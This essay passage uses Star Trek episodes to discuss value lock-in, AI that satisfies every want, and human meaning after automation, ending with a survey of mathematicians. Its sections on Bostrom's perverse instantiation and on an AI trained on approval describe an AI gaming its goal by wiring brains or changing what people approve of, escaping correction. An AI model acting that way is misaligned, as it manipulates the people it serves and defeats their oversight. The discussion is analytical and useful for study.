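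Neither Pearce nor Gómez-Emilsson has shown that such a state is achievable, and human brains may not allow people to be both deeply content and driven. If they do allow it, Kirk's argument fails at its first step, because people could have paradise without stagnating. Yudkowsky's worry about freedom would remain, as would the worry Pearce presses hardest, which is about suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview thirty years after the manifesto, William Joy introduces Pearce as a lexical negative utilitarian, someone who puts relieving suffering ahead of any amount of added pleasure. For someone with that view, what the cure did to Leila matters more than the loss of the colonists' bliss.

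## Lock-in and an AI that satisfies every want

If one person takes a happiness pill, everyone else can still object. On Omicron Ceti III, soon almost no one is left to object, because the spores make nearly everyone who lands content with life there. The colonists' way of life could feel good and still be a mistake, and they might never find out.

### When a society stops changing its mind

The philosopher William MacAskill calls this kind of danger value lock-in. *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defines it as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, last for an extremely long time (quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*). MacAskill compares society to hot glass, which may set in a beautiful shape or a deformed one and is much harder to change afterwards. The comparison is based on the idea that history moves from early flexibility to later rigidity, which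 *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls contentious.

The online reference entry *Value lock-in* defines lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered." That wording fits the colony poorly because nothing physically stops the colonists from leaving. A starship in orbit offers to take them, but they don't want to go.

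*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, deals with this problem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) The paper counts a feature of the world as locked in at some point if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. The definition is based on what people will probably do rather than what they are able to do, because it is hard to say what options someone has if their makers designed them to dislike change.

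In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows and describes how lock-in might come about. He doesn't expect a future dictatorship to resemble *The Handmaid's Tale*, whose population secretly hates the regime, because if rulers could design people's preferences, the people would support them sincerely and nobody would need watching. The colony on Omicron Ceti III needs no secret police for much the same reason. MacAskill also describes preferences that include a wish to keep them, such as wanting to obey a religious teacher and to go on wanting that.

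The colony comes close to lock-in within a few hours. The colonists already want to stay, the spores convert the crew members who might have reported them, Uhura cuts the link to Starfleet, and the crew abandons the only ship. By the time Kirk packs his suitcase, everyone nearby who could end the arrangement is either happy with it or about to be. It ends only because Kirk recovers from the spores by accident.

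To see how much the conversions matter, consider some invented numbers. Suppose outsiders have a one-in-three chance each year of ending the colony's way of life, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that it lasts ten years is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. Now suppose the spores win over almost every outsider who comes near, so the yearly chance of its ending drops to one in a thousand. The chance that it lasts ten years rises to 0.999^10, or about 99%. The colonists are equally contented in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from converting the people who might have interfered.

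Even if the colony's risk of ending were only one in a thousand each year, it would be far from permanent. It would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 50% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

But the risk could fall over time. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then another forty. If the colony's one-in-three risk halved every year, it would have about a 47% chance of lasting ten years and almost the same chance of lasting forever.

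It isn't clear that the colony was on that path. Starfleet would probably send a second starship to look for a missing one, so capturing the Enterprise might have raised the risk before lowering it. The rest of the galaxy also kept its old values, so this was never global lock-in. And strong emotion could still free people inside the colony.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill expects AGI to make lock-in possible partly because software need never die, and Hanson replies that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlast their members, yet their values often change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways for an institution run by AI to prevent such drift. When in doubt, it could consult a fresh copy of an AI with the original values, or take a majority vote among many AIs. The colony has a crude equivalent,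 since the plants could presumably give another dose to anyone who recovered, but nobody checked on Kirk. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every source of drift, and a planner might miss something like an old medal in a safe.

Kirk could have made a better argument from lock-in than his unsupported claim that stagnation is bad for people. The colonists have lost the means of finding out whether they are wrong. They can still think, but they have little reason to look for faults in a life that satisfies them, and they convert the visitors who might look instead. That would be a reason for caution even if the colony were a good place to live, because the colonists couldn't correct any mistakes they made.

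The argument doesn't justify everything Kirk does. Some things may be worth making permanent, such as the basic human rights that Finnveden and colleagues mention. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to regulate how values compete might itself cause lock-in. A Starfleet that broke up every society it thought too contented would pose the same danger.

### An AI told to make people happy

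In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI far more capable than people, whose makers have given it the goal of making us happy. It does this by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, because the AI achieves its goal as written but in a way its makers never intended. The AI may understand that they meant something else, but it would still use the electrodes because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its makers meant.

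The spores fit this case closely. Sandoval wanted to turn a planet into a garden, and the spores made him content by ending that wish. They weren't following anyone's instructions, but they would have fulfilled a request that asked only for contented colonists.

Bostrom's example assumes that the makers write the goal down. Developers now train AI systems largely on human writing and on people's judgments of the systems' answers, so a system may well know that its makers don't want electrodes. Training on those judgments could still cause the same problem. If developers reward an AI whenever people approve of what it does, it can earn the reward by serving them better or by changing what they approve of.

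Asking people afterwards might not reveal which of these had happened. The colonists on Omicron Ceti III would have said they were very satisfied. An AI of this kind could therefore cause lock-in without anybody planning it, because the people best placed to correct it would be those whose minds it had changed.

### An AI that supplies everything

An AI could also try to satisfy people without altering their minds, by giving them whatever they asked for. The spores are a poor model of this, because they removed the colonists' wants instead of meeting them.

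"I, Mudd", a Star Trek episode that aired eight months later, is a better model. Androids seize the Enterprise and take its crew to a planet where they attend to every request. They have a fine laboratory for McCoy and can offer Uhura an android body that won't age. The crew keep control of their own minds, and some are tempted. The androids think humans are too greedy and aggressive to look after themselves, so they plan to serve people across the galaxy until humanity depends on them completely.

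Kirk tells one of the androids that he is unhappy because he wants the Enterprise. It replies that the Enterprise is a mechanical device, not a desire. The androids could satisfy this want only by letting him go, which would defeat their plan. Similarly, if people want some control over their own future, an AI can't satisfy every want while keeping that control for itself.

A dispute among AI companies in November 2026 was about who should make decisions, not about contentment. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against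 handing human control over to AI*, he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug.

If an AI doesn't alter people's minds, they can still complain, so its mistakes should be easier to correct than the spores'. In "I, Mudd", Kirk's crew stay discontented enough to plot, and they escape by behaving so illogically that the androids break down. But dependence could still trap people, though more slowly than the spores, which take only minutes. People might hand over one task at a time because each handover saved them trouble, forget how to do the work themselves, and end up unable to take it back. This could happen even if the AI understood everyone correctly and deceived no one.

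### Whether people can choose their own challenges

Even if people kept control, they might be left with nothing worth doing. Bostrom considers this possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* presents the book's answers as replies to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

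A person who objects only to wireheading could spend the time appreciating art, with a mind improved for the purpose. If even great art ran out, they could still enjoy tea, since the 162,330th cup may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. A person who wants the chance of failure could take up sport or climb Everest. It wouldn't matter that a machine could carry them to the summit, because that wouldn't count as climbing it, just as hiring a helicopter doesn't today.

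Someone who needs to make a difference to others is harder to satisfy. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb spares someone sadness. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky but sees a more natural version in playing for a team your community cares about. For people who reject that too, Bostrom can offer mainly ritual and honoring the wishes of the dead. If your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, for example, a machine can't do that for you.

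Yudkowsky had worked on the same problem in a series of essays from 2008 and 2009 on fun theory, his name for the study of what would make a very good future enjoyable to live in. He observes that people who buy a computer game don't want a button that wins it for them, and concludes that a good future would still have challenges, but better ones than dull work. He doesn't think games are enough, though. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, enormously capable machines called Minds run a society of plenty, and Yudkowsky objects that they overshadow the human characters and leave them little important to do. He would prefer a superintelligence that worked more like a set of fair background rules, within which people's own choices decided how their lives went.

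*Does meaning require authorship?*, a short essay from 2026, applies this worry to the real future. It responds to Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which describes how AI could make people healthier, richer and freer. It argues that many people find meaning in being a cause, not just in enjoying the results. A scientist wants to make the discovery, and a doctor wants to save lives. If AI does both better, people will still find ways to fill the day, but the future won't depend on them.

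McCoy briefly faces this problem when Sandoval tells him that a healthy colony doesn't need a doctor. Kirk's signal had put McCoy in a bad temper, but the remark would have delighted a doctor who only wanted people to be well. McCoy also wants to be the one who heals them, and nobody can give him that without first making somebody ill.

Whether a difficulty has to be real to matter depends on what "real" means. Everest is just as high and cold when a machine could lift you off it, so a climb you choose can still be hard, though usually nobody needs you to make it. It can also be dangerous. Bostrom mentions, almost in passing, zones without the machines, where a climber who falls dies. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but he asks what should happen when a dying climber changes his mind and begs for rescue.

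The colonists' history gives some support to the idea that people can choose their challenges. If Earth had already ended poverty, nobody had to go and farm Omicron Ceti III. But the colonists also expected to have a garden only if they made it. If an AI could have planted the whole planet in an afternoon, their years of digging might have seemed more like a hobby.

Alexander doubts that even hobbies would survive perfect technology. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift, there would be little reason to hold the contest. Chess is a more hopeful example, because people still play one another with enthusiasm even though computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997. But chess was always a game, and no one outside it depended on the results.

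Challenges that people choose for themselves can probably replace effort they enjoy for its own sake, but are a weaker replacement for work that other people need. Alexander is right that most people don't transform society now and are "just sort of getting by". Still, a nurse or a parent doesn't have to change history to be needed by somebody, and an AI that supplied everything might end that need.

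### What happened to the mathematicians

Mathematics offers some early evidence about people whose effort AI is displacing. In 2026, AI systems began solving prominent open problems faster than most mathematicians had expected. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

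Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, also reports that AI had left 77% of the survey's respondents less motivated to do research and 10% more motivated. Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 people said very unhappy and six said very happy.

Some written comments that Brandenberger and colleagues collected resemble McCoy's complaint. One respondent had written papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs discovered by AI. The respondent wrote that the results were nice and would help on a CV, "but I am not proud of them." Another found it hard to do research or go to seminars when it felt as though no individual's work would matter much in the future.

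That is some evidence that people won't happily carry on with a challenge once a machine can do it for them. But the respondents were early in their careers, and Romero reports that 76% thought AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track job. An AI that supplied everything would remove the fear of unemployment, which might restore much of the lost motivation. But at least one respondent was less worried about getting such a job than about what value a mathematician would bring to it in five or ten years.

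The survey can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure how content respondents were with their lives, or ask whether they would keep doing mathematics if they no longer needed a salary. It also recorded only what people expected to do. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check rather than rigorous data collection, and nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released AI solutions to more than 700 further problems. A better test of chosen challenges would be to find mathematicians with secure incomes, in a field where AI had already proved everything they cared about, and see how many still worked on proofs of their own.
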